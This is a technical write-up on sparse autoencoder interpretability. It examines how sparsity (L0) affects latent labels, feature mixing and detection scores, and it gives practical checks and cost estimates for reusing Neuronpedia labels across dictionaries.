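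In their transcoder study, Paulo and colleagues give exact figures for one small change in L0. They trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M and scored about 500 latents from each. Skip transcoders add a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output.

| | Detection, k = 32 | Detection, k = 64 | Fuzzing, k = 32 | Fuzzing, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.746 | 0.718 |
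| Transcoder | 0.787 | 0.775 | 0.854 | 0.837 |
| Skip transcoder | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 0.869 |

Averages over 500 latents could differ by about 0.02 by chance, so the SAE's drop of 0.03 is probably real, but the added weak activations could explain all of it. In the invented example, three tenths of the activations changed the score by more than 0.03, and doubling $k$ doubles the average number of activations per latent. The skip transcoder's detection and fuzzing scores did not fall, so having more active latents doesn't always lower these two scores. By contrast, simulation scores rose from 0.28 to 0.30 for the SAE and fell from 0.47 to 0.42 for the skip transcoder, but they cover only 50 latents per dictionary.

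The SAEBench test may exaggerate the trend. As Wang and colleagues describe it, each test text is a window of 21 tokens, which counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its highest activation on any token. The latent can therefore be active in some of its ten random windows. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 50, an average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. If these activations occurred independently, about 6% of random windows would contain one. With an L0 of 820, the latent fires on 5% of tokens, and 66% of random windows would contain an activation. A label that covers only the strong activations would then be wrong about most of the random windows.

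The real share is probably much lower, because activations cluster in the same passages, a few latents fire far more often than the rest, and the 1% limit excludes the weakest activations. Still, the share should rise with L0, which would lower scores even if the strong activations remained just as easy to describe. The transcoder study avoids this problem because it uses only negative examples on which the latent doesn't fire.

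Karvonen and colleagues note that many of their measures correlate strongly with L0, and they recommend comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200. The same advice applies to re-scoring.

### Comparing two dictionaries on the same texts

The experimenter can distinguish lost activations from a change of meaning by scoring both latents on the same set of texts. The set should include texts where at least one latent fires and texts where neither does.

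The results are easiest to interpret when grouped by activation strength. The experimenter sorts the active texts by their activation in the dictionary with the higher L0, reports the share accepted in each tenth, and notes where the sparser latent also fires. The order must come from one dictionary because the same activation value can be strong in one and weak in the other. In the invented example, acceptance would rise from 65% to 95% over the seven tenths that the latents share. The overall average would improve, but the breakdown would show that the label fits exactly as well as before.

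Another check is to raise the threshold of the latent in the denser dictionary until it fires as often as its match in the sparser one. If the label still scores differently on the two latents, the number of activations can't be the reason. Either the latents respond to different things, or the match was poor. The published comparisons of L0 described here include neither check, and they score new labels for each dictionary separately.

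### Why a low L0 mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE whose L0 is below that value learns wrong directions. They use "features" to mean the concepts that the model really represents, and "true L0" to mean the average number of the model's features present on a token.

A small example shows why too low an L0 rewards mixing. Let cooking and baking be two perpendicular directions of length 1. Cooking is present alone on 40% of tokens, both are present on 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The SAE has a latent for each but may use only one per token. Let the cooking latent point along $\alpha$ parts cooking and $1 - \alpha$ parts baking, scaled to length 1. If $P_1$ is the share of tokens with cooking alone and $P_{12}$ the share with both, the average squared error is

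$$\frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the latent represents cooking correctly but misses baking completely, for an error of 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the error is 0.31 on tokens with cooking alone but only 0.08 on tokens with both. The average falls to 0.154, so training favours the mixed latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version for any number of features. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, tilting a latent slightly towards an omitted feature reduces the error. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. The cause resembles feature hedging in narrow dictionaries, except that here the SAE has enough latents but can't use enough of them at once.

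They tested this in a toy model with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8.

- With a positive correlation, the latents for the other four features each took on a positive share of the first.
- With a negative correlation, they took on a negative share.
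- With no correlation, they stayed correct.

The proof doesn't fully explain these results. It covers SAEs without bias terms, where a positive share is always rewarded, whether or not the features are correlated. Bias terms probably explain the difference, because they can supply the average amount of an omitted feature. A latent then needs to add only the amount above or below that average.

Negative shares could be common in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative share of "Harry Potter". Its label would seem accurate on almost any text, but the latent might not activate on a French poem about Harry Potter.

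Their larger toy model has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was wrong to some degree. They then built the correct dictionary by hand and ran it with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained, mixed dictionary. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

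### Estimating the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain a share of the same feature, their directions become more alike. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

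Here $h$ is the width and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If two otherwise perpendicular latents contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a third direction, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so two shares of 0.5 give 0.25. For comparison, random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017.

In the larger toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then computed it for BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In these SAEs, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 did best at sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier can recognise known concepts from a few latents. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250.

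The estimate is approximate. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, so it is better for ruling out an L0 that is much too low than for finding the exact optimum. It matched sparse probing less closely at high L0. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the toy model, an SAE with only 25 latents should have an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11 because it can represent only half the features.

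A single L0 may not suit every latent. In a BatchTopK SAE, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high, possibly because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole dictionary.

Another limitation is that $c_{\text{dec}}$ describes a whole dictionary, so it can't identify which latents are mixed or which labels are wrong. A single value means little, so the experimenter needs to compare dictionaries that differ in L0 but are otherwise alike. Public collections often include such sets, and computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ for them requires no new training.

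### A latent can be easy to label and still be mixed

Labels score best at low L0, but the toy models and $c_{\text{dec}}$ suggest that latents in such dictionaries are mixed. These findings can both be right, because detection tests whether a label predicts when a latent fires, while mixing concerns what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

In the cooking example, the mixed latent and a pure cooking latent both fire on every token with cooking and on no others. The label "cooking" therefore gets a perfect detection score on either latent, although the mixed latent also adds baking wherever it fires. Simulation would reveal part of the problem, because the mixed latent's activation is 0.83 on tokens with cooking alone and 1.39 on tokens with cooking and baking. The label doesn't indicate this difference, and if the scorer predicts the same strength for all cooking tokens, the correlation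 is 0.87 instead of 1.

In that example, the label would reliably show which texts involve cooking, but not what happens if someone strengthens or removes the latent. Tests of a latent's effects are therefore more relevant to mixing than detection is.

SAEs with a higher L0 do better on some of those tests. One SAEBench test swaps the values of chosen latents to try to make the language model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with an L0 above 400 did best on this test and on another that removes latents for one concept and checks whether other concepts remain. They suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into fewer active latents. But a higher L0 did not show the same advantage on a related test, which removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier. No single L0 was best on every measure, and they consider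 values between 50 and 150 a reasonable compromise. That range is below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate.

Steering also tests a latent's direction. The experimenter adds the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it writes, and a judge rates whether the labeled concept appears and whether the text is still relevant and fluent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed latents are the reason steering with SAEs often disappoints. Among Wang and colleagues' 90 SAEs, those with more interpretable latents steered only slightly better. The rank correlation was 0.30, so about 65% of SAE pairs fall in the same order in both rankings.

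The correlation also depended on L0. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. With 15 SAEs per group, only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a latent's direction matches its label, especially in SAEs with a high L0.

These results don't clearly support the mixing account either. Within four of the five architectures, SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to steer better. Scores were highest at low L0, so we would not expect this if sparse dictionaries had the worst directions. But the groups combined SAEs from three language models, so differences between the models could have produced the pattern.

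### Training one SAE for several L0 values

An SAE that works at several L0 values would let an experimenter change sparsity without having to match latents. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, propose such a method, HierarchicalTopK. For each token, it reconstructs the activation vector from the single strongest latent, then from the two strongest, and so on up to $K$. Training reduces the average error:

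$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ uses the $j$ strongest latents. With $K = 128$ and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one such SAE reconstructed at least as well as separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for 32, 64 or 128 active latents.

Its detection score was also almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for an L0 of 128 tended to score lower than those trained for 32. All these SAEs have the same number of active latents at each L0, so that number alone can't explain the lower scores. How the SAE learned to use those latents must matter too. However, the test, which came from SAEBench, includes few weak activations, so it may miss problems that appear mainly among them.

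A stable score also does not show that the latents do not mix features. Balagansky and colleagues did not test for mixing. If the correct L0 for this layer is at least 200, all 128 terms in their loss use too few latents and, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument, would reward mixing.

The method is still useful for studying labels. When the experimenter changes $k$ after training, each latent keeps its index, encoder and decoder direction, and only the texts on which it fires change. Scoring a label at $k = 32$ that was written at $k = 128$ would therefore measure the effect of lost activations while the latent's direction stays fixed. Balagansky and colleagues report average scores at each setting, but not how an individual label's score changes with $k$.

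An ordinary SAE allows the same experiment, but more of its latents end up firing very rarely. Balagansky and colleagues lowered $k$ on SAEs trained with $k = 128$ and counted the latents that fired less than once per 100,000 tokens. This number grew faster for TopK and BatchTopK than for HierarchicalTopK. A latent that rare has fewer than 100 activations in a sample of 10 million tokens, which is too few to write and test a label the usual way.

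### Moving a label between L0 values

The table lists what to expect when a label is carried from one dictionary to another of equal width, assuming both L0 values are at or below the correct one. None of the L0 studies above scored a carried-over label, so every expectation about the label is untested, even where there is evidence for the change in the latent.

| Move | Change in the latent | Expected effect on the old label | Evidence for the change |
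|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high L0 | Also fires on weaker texts | More misses | Follows from how L0 works |
| Low to high L0 | Contains less of correlated concepts | A label for the main concept still fits, while one for a combination fits less well | Toy models, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ in two language models |
| Low to high L0 | Absorption decreases | A general label makes fewer errors on specific words | SAEBench |
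| High to low L0 | Loses weaker texts | A higher score with random negatives, but more false positives on the lost texts | Follows from how L0 works |
| High to low L0 | Takes on correlated concepts | Still predicts most activations, but omits part of what the latent adds | Toy models, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ in two language models |
| High to low L0 | May become almost silent | Too few texts for a score | Measured when $k$ is lowered after training |

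When a label is moved to an SAE with a higher L0, weak activations lower its score but less absorption raises it, so the raw score may rise or fall. For a label such as "words that start with S", the gain from words like "short" could be larger than the loss from weak activations. The reuse gap should be more stable, since weak activations also lower a fresh label's score.

Re-scoring is particularly risky for labels written from the strongest activations. In the cooking example, the mixed latent fires most strongly when baking is also present, so the explainer might call it "baking". A test that uses only the strongest texts would give this label a perfect score. In a dictionary with a higher L0, the pure cooking latent fires equally strongly with and without baking, so the label would fit only half of the active texts and its score would fall to 0.75. The drop would wrongly suggest that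 the move had damaged the label, even though the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens. A test over the whole activation range would have given 0.75 in both dictionaries.

The experimenter should usually still be able to find the right latent despite mixing. The pure and mixed cooking latents have a decoder cosine of 0.83, well above the common threshold of 0.7. A mixed latent falls below that threshold only when other concepts make up more than about half of its squared length. This could happen if L0 is far too low. In the toy model with five features, the latents barely resembled the true features when L0 was below 1.7.

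If someone makes the target dictionary by continuing to train the source dictionary at another L0, it may matter whether L0 goes up or down. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried both in their toy model, which had a true L0 of 11. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually down to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones. A real dictionary trained further at a higher L0 might therefore keep much of its old mixing, and its old labels might fit better than they would in a dictionary trained at the higher L0 from the start.

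## Reusing labels stored on Neuronpedia and other public dashboards

Most people who reuse a label download it from a public site, so they also inherit someone else's choice of dictionary, example texts and explainer. If they are mistaken about any of these, they may wrongly conclude that the label failed to carry over to another autoencoder.

Neuronpedia is the site that comes up most often in this literature. In March 2025 it held over 60 million latents and similar units from 11 models, and over 50 million labels (Lin, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). One latent can have several labels, so at least about 10 million of these units had none.

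### What an entry holds

Neuronpedia identifies each entry by its model, source and latent number. The source is a short name for the dictionary. According to the notes for Neuronpedia's Python library, it starts with the layer and usually includes other details, such as the width. The table shows what Neuronpedia lists for one latent.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B |
| Source | 16-gemmascope-res-16k |
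| Latent number | 11946 |
| Configuration | Gemma Scope, base model, layer 16, 16,384 latents, average L0 of 78 |
| Texts searched for examples | 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile |
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 0.532% |
| Tokens it promotes most | "export", "format", "output" and variants |
| Label 1 | Data import and export functions (GPT-4o mini, method oai_token-act-pair) |
| Label 2 | File exporting and formats (Gemini 2.0 Flash, method np_acts-logits-general) |
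| Label 3 | Exporting files and formats (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, same method as label 2) |
| Score | None shown |

The configuration matters more than it seems to, because it is the only field here that gives the L0.

The texts total about 4.7 million tokens, but the entries for Gemma 2 9B use only 3.1 million. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have about 30 active tokens in the smaller sample, too few to write a label and test it by the usual method.

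Anyone can fetch a single entry from Neuronpedia as structured data, but the bulk files are better for a random sample because users who request thousands of latents one by one will hit the site's rate limits. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers complete exports for some SAEs and promises most others within 48 hours of a request.

It is hard to find out how many labels have scores. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older guide, mentions that some do but doesn't give a number, and neither does *Introduction*, the front page of the current documentation. It's safest to assume that a downloaded label has no score unless the file includes one.

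### Two dictionaries of the same width

Gemma Scope includes dictionaries with different L0 values for the same layer and width, and short source names often omit the L0. Paulo and colleagues published labels for Gemma 2 9B dictionaries and listed the L0 of each. At several layers, the dictionary that Neuronpedia hosts under the plain source name differs from the one they labeled.

| Layer and width | L0 of the dictionary Paulo and colleagues labelled | L0 of Neuronpedia's default |
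|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, 16,000 latents | 51 | 100 |
| Layer 31, 16,000 latents | 35 | 114 |
| Layer 32, 131,000 latents | 51 | 88 |
| Layer 33, 16,000 latents | 34 | 114 |

For layer 33, Neuronpedia also hosts the sparser dictionary, on the page *gemma-2-9b · 33-gemmascope-res-16k-l0_32plus*. The average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens in that dictionary and 0.7% in the default one. Joining the two sets of labels by model, layer, width and latent number would attach every label for this layer to the wrong dictionary.

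A reader looking up an example can run into the same problem. Paulo and colleagues illustrate intervention scores with a latent that pushes the model toward words about reputation, which is number 157 in the layer 32 dictionary with an L0 of 51. The plain source name for that layer and width leads to Neuronpedia's dictionary with an L0 of 88, where number 157 is a latent from another training run.

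This mistake may be harder to notice in Gemma Scope than elsewhere. All its SAEs started from the same seed, so two dictionaries of equal width probably began with identical weights, and some latents may have stayed close to their same-index counterparts. Some misattached labels would then fit anyway. Computing the decoder cosines between latents with the same index takes minutes and would show what fraction do.

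The L0 in a file name is also only a label, and the measured value can differ. For the layer 9 dictionary with a nominal L0 of 100, Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* reports a measured L0 of 105.3. An experimenter who measures 105 has the right file, but should store its full name instead of the measured value. File names in the newer Gemma Scope 2 can contain a setting such as "l0_small" instead of a number, as in the example in Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, so readers can't tell from the name alone how sparse the dictionary is.

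### Base models and chat models

Gemma 2 9B has base and instruction-tuned versions, and Gemma Scope has separate SAEs for some layers of the instruction-tuned one. Neuronpedia uses the same source names for both versions. For example, the source 9-gemmascope-res-131k under Gemma-2-9B-IT is a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned model, with an L0 of 121, according to its Neuronpedia configuration. Only the model part of the identifier distinguishes it from a base-model dictionary, and people lose that part when they name a label file after the source alone.

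Google's page for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs trained on the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model mistakenly says in one sentence that they were trained on the 270-million-parameter base model. The sentence was probably left over from another page in the series. This doesn't affect anyone who loads the files by name, but it could easily mislead someone who copies the description into a record of where the labels came from.

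The instruction-tuned entry also takes its examples from the Pile, which is mostly web pages, books, papers and code. If a latent responds to something that occurs mainly in conversations with an assistant, the explainer may never have seen an example of it. For some later releases, including SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia shows examples from both chats and other text. Anyone moving an old label for a chat model to another dictionary should first test it on chats as well.

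### Several labels for one latent

Latent 12133 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B has three labels on Neuronpedia, all written with the same method:

- GPT-4o mini described key terms in medical studies and clinical data analysis.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku described programming tokens and commands, especially for configuration.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 described technical terms for methods and components in scientific and programming documents.

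If an experimenter used the first label as the old one and generated the new one with a pipeline using Claude, the two would seem to describe unrelated latents, even if the dictionary had not changed. By contrast, the three labels for latent 11946 all describe exporting files. Comparing a latent's stored labels therefore takes almost no effort and identifies some of the doubtful ones. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the explainers may all have been given the same few examples.

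Labels for the same latent can also differ in breadth. For latent 9144 in layer 28, Neuronpedia lists a GPT-4o mini label about research on stellar phenomena and a Gemini label about the word "solar" and chemical abundance. Texts about distant stars would be good hard negatives for testing which label is right.

Many of these extra labels date from late 2025, when Neuronpedia relabelled parts of Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia's announcement, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, describes a new general explainer designed for reasoning models and lists the relabelled dictionaries.

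| Model | Widths | Layers relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 16,000 and 131,000 | 9, 20, 31 |

These 26 dictionaries have about 1.6 million latents, though the announcement includes no promise of a new label for each. Neuronpedia also added three layers of Gemma 2 27B.

The SAEs did not change. Someone who downloaded the label for latent 11946 before the refresh would have got the one by GPT-4o mini, while someone who takes the newest label today gets one by Gemini. Two papers can therefore cite the same latent with different labels, and both can be accurate about what the site showed. The old labels are still on the entries above, so a user can recover them if the download keeps every label for each latent.

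The refresh also skipped some layers; in Gemma 2 9B, it covers layers 24 and 26 but not 25. If labels in the even layers now seem more specific than those in the odd ones, the explainer is the first thing to suspect. A re-scoring test that takes its source labels from one layer and its comparison labels from the next would pick up this difference, and researchers who reported it as a reuse gap would wrongly attribute it to the SAE.

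The new explainer is probably the one documented in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*. It receives 24 tokens around the strongest activation in each example, the token with that activation, and the ten tokens that the latent promotes most. Some of its recent labels are broken. The label for one latent in a Gemma 3 transcoder is thousands of characters of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's reasoning about what to write, cut off before it reaches an answer. Another latent's label is the single letter "M". Filtering labels by length before scoring would catch both.

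That leaked reasoning reveals some of the instructions, which were to use 3 to 20 words and avoid phrases such as "words related to". GPT-4o mini's labels on the same site contain many such phrases. Some of the difference between an old and a new label is therefore stylistic, and a similarity score between their texts would include it.

### Input labels and output labels

The newer method shows the explainer which tokens a latent promotes, so its labels can describe what the latent makes the model write. Detection and fuzzing test only whether a label predicts when the latent fires.

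GPT-4o mini's label on Neuronpedia for latent 33 in the default layer 33 dictionary is about education and personalised learning, but the ten tokens the latent promotes most are all forms of "mathematics", one of them in Chinese. The latent may fire on texts about teaching and tend to precede mentions of mathematics, or the label may have missed the subject. An explainer that had been given the promoted tokens would almost certainly have mentioned mathematics, and that label could score better or worse on detection depending on which of these possibilities is true.

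Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a label based on example texts can't specify what would change in the model if the latent were removed. They looked for latents whose promoted tokens form a coherent group, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". About a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 9B qualified, although that share depends on the thresholds they chose. To check that these groups weren't just a coincidence of the weights, they removed 100 such latents per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for the top promoted token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with at most 0.13 for latents without a coherent group.

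So the promoted tokens are worth reading, at least for the quarter of latents where they make sense. If they are unrelated to the stored label, the experimenter shouldn't use that label to predict the effect of strengthening the latent, even if the label has a high detection score. Comparing promoted tokens is also a quick check when moving labels to a new dictionary. If the source latent promotes "export" and its match promotes "import", the old label needs a closer look.

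### Labels written from the strongest examples

Both labelling methods on these entries rely on a latent's strongest activations, which tends to make labels too narrow. The clearest case is the "buffer" latent from Paulo and colleagues. Its label from the strongest examples missed "buff" and "Buffy" and did worse on both detection and fuzzing than the label from the whole range, with fuzzing scores of 0.80 and 0.95. For the food latent, however, the label from the strongest examples did better on both tests, scoring 0.89 on fuzzing against 0.57 for the vague label from the whole range.

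Across more than 500 latents, the medians are much closer together than these two cases suggest.

| Examples the explainer saw | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from the strongest examples score highest on embedding, perhaps because those examples give the label a definite subject and embedding responds mainly to subject matter. Paulo and colleagues also found that these labels were better at rejecting texts where the feature is inactive and worse at accepting texts where it is weakly active. Their inactive texts were random, so almost any label could reject them easily. With hard negatives, the narrow labels might score as well as the others or even better, but the published comparison doesn't include that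 test.

A drop of 0.02 in the median is no reason to discard a whole set of stored labels. Individual cases matter more, because the fresh label will often come from a pipeline that samples the whole range. When it does, the reuse gap needs the same correction as after any other change of pipeline. FADE's clarity measure would not show that the "buffer" label is too narrow, since texts about buffers do activate the latent.

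### Labels written without any examples

In 2026, Neuronpedia began to experiment with labels that don't depend on example texts and instead come from natural language autoencoders, or NLAs (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation vector into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the second vector is close to the first. In the NLAs that the paper evaluated, the reconstruction captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

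Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer a latent's vector instead of an activation vector. The verbalizer had never trained on such vectors, but it sometimes produced a description that matched the texts on which the latent fired most strongly. They call the experiment "super unscientific", admit that they don't know why it works, and ask someone to test it properly.

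If it works, it would be useful for rare latents, which may not have enough texts for an ordinary label. It also removes the choice of examples as a source of noise, although the verbalizer samples its words at random, so its output can vary between runs.

The verbalizer receives only a direction, though, which is a weakness for re-scoring. Two latents with the same direction get equivalent labels, even if one has a higher threshold and fires on a third as many tokens, or if absorption keeps one from firing on some tokens where its concept is present. These are among the main changes that a re-scoring test needs to detect. An NLA label could be a useful third candidate alongside the old label and a newly generated one, but two matching NLA labels are not evidence that an old label still fits.

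NLAs also confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example in which the description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right. The same error in a label would replace a broad subject with one invented instance, which would cause many misses in detection.

Lin and Chanin also added three ways to score ordinary labels with an NLA. One turns the label into a vector and compares it with the latent's vector, and its scores were almost always very bad. The other two compare the label's wording with either the verbalizer's full description or only its last paragraph, and they work somewhat better. Neither tests whether the label predicts anything. Van der Ben and colleagues found that text similarity is high even between labels that have little in common, so a score of 0.8 is uninformative without a score for shuffled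 labels to compare it with.

### What a stored score refers to

A reader of Neuronpedia can come across several numbers that all look like the quality of a label.

| Number | What it measures | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Older label scores | One label on one latent, with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 as scorer | 100 |
| eleuther_fuzz | Balanced accuracy of one label on one latent | 1 |
| nla_verbalizer | Similarity between a label and an NLA's description | 1 |
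| AutoInterp | Average accuracy for 1,000 latents of one dictionary | 1 |

The last one, the AutoInterp score of 0.85 for the layer 9 dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, is the easiest to misread. It measures labels generated for SAEBench, not the labels a user would download for that dictionary. It is also a plain accuracy on texts that mostly don't activate the feature being scored, so it is less impressive than a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

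A fuzzing score is specific to both the label and the latent whose activations were used to mark the texts. Neuronpedia's version of the scorer also runs at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run would give a slightly different score even on the same texts. In a re-scoring test, stored scores are useful only for checking the set-up. If the experimenter's own score for the source latent is far below the stored one, something in the set-up is probably wrong.

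### A short audit

Before relying on a set of downloaded labels, an experimenter can check a sample in five steps.

1. Keep the export file and note the download date. For every label, record the model, the full name of the dictionary including its L0, the latent number, the labelling method and the explainer.
2. Remove broken labels, and count the latents that have none.
3. Draw 300 labelled latents at random. Picking them through the site's search box would favour latents with clear labels.
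4. Score the old labels on the original dictionary, next to shuffled ones.
5. Find each latent's match in the new dictionary, and score the old label, a fresh one and a shuffled one there, as in the full test.

Step 4 comes first because it can end the audit early. If the old labels score no better than shuffled ones on their own dictionary, the most likely cause is a wrong L0 variant or a wrong model, which the experimenter can fix in an afternoon. If the dictionary is right and the labels still score poorly, there is no point in moving them to another dictionary.

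With 300 latents, the share of failed labels has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points when it is near 20%. That is precise enough to choose between reusing the labels, repairing them, and replacing them. Reuse makes sense if most latents have a match and the average reuse gap stays within a preset limit, such as 0.03, even with hard negatives. Repair is worth trying if most failures are of one kind, such as labels that are too broad. Otherwise the dictionary needs new labels.

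Repairing labels by hand has a mixed record. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, interpretability researchers wrote labels using Neuronpedia, testing their own prompts and steering the model. Their labels scored 58%, compared with 84% for Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, people did as well as Llama 3.1 70B. In Neuronpedia's early labelling game for neurons, players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. The game had leaderboards, so players had a reason to write labels that would score well. People may need that kind of feedback to do well. If so, hand-repaired labels should get their final score on texts that the writers haven't seen.

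Prices change every few months, so token counts are a better guide than dollar costs. The table assumes 100 active texts, 100 random negatives and 100 hard negatives per latent, for both detection and fuzzing, at the token counts that Paulo and colleagues measured. It uses illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and assumes a new label takes 2,500 input and 50 output tokens.

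| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: two labels for each of 300 latents | 66 million | 0.9 million | $70 |
| Step 5: three labels for each of 300 latents | 99 million | 1.3 million | $105 |
| New labels for 16,384 latents | 41 million | 0.8 million | $45 |
| New labels for 131,072 latents | 328 million | 6.6 million | $360 |

The whole audit would cost 57 dollars instead of 175 at about 0.34 dollars per million tokens, the price implied by Paulo and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 70B. A discount for repeated prompt text would lower the cost further. These figures exclude the cost of running the language model and the two SAEs over the corpus.

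For a single small dictionary, writing new labels for every latent is therefore cheaper than auditing the old ones. An audit becomes cheaper when the alternative is relabelling many wide dictionaries. Labelling all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, at 131,072 latents each, would cost about $15,000 at the same prices. An audit is also the only way to find out whether a published result that relied on the old labels would hold up in the new dictionary.
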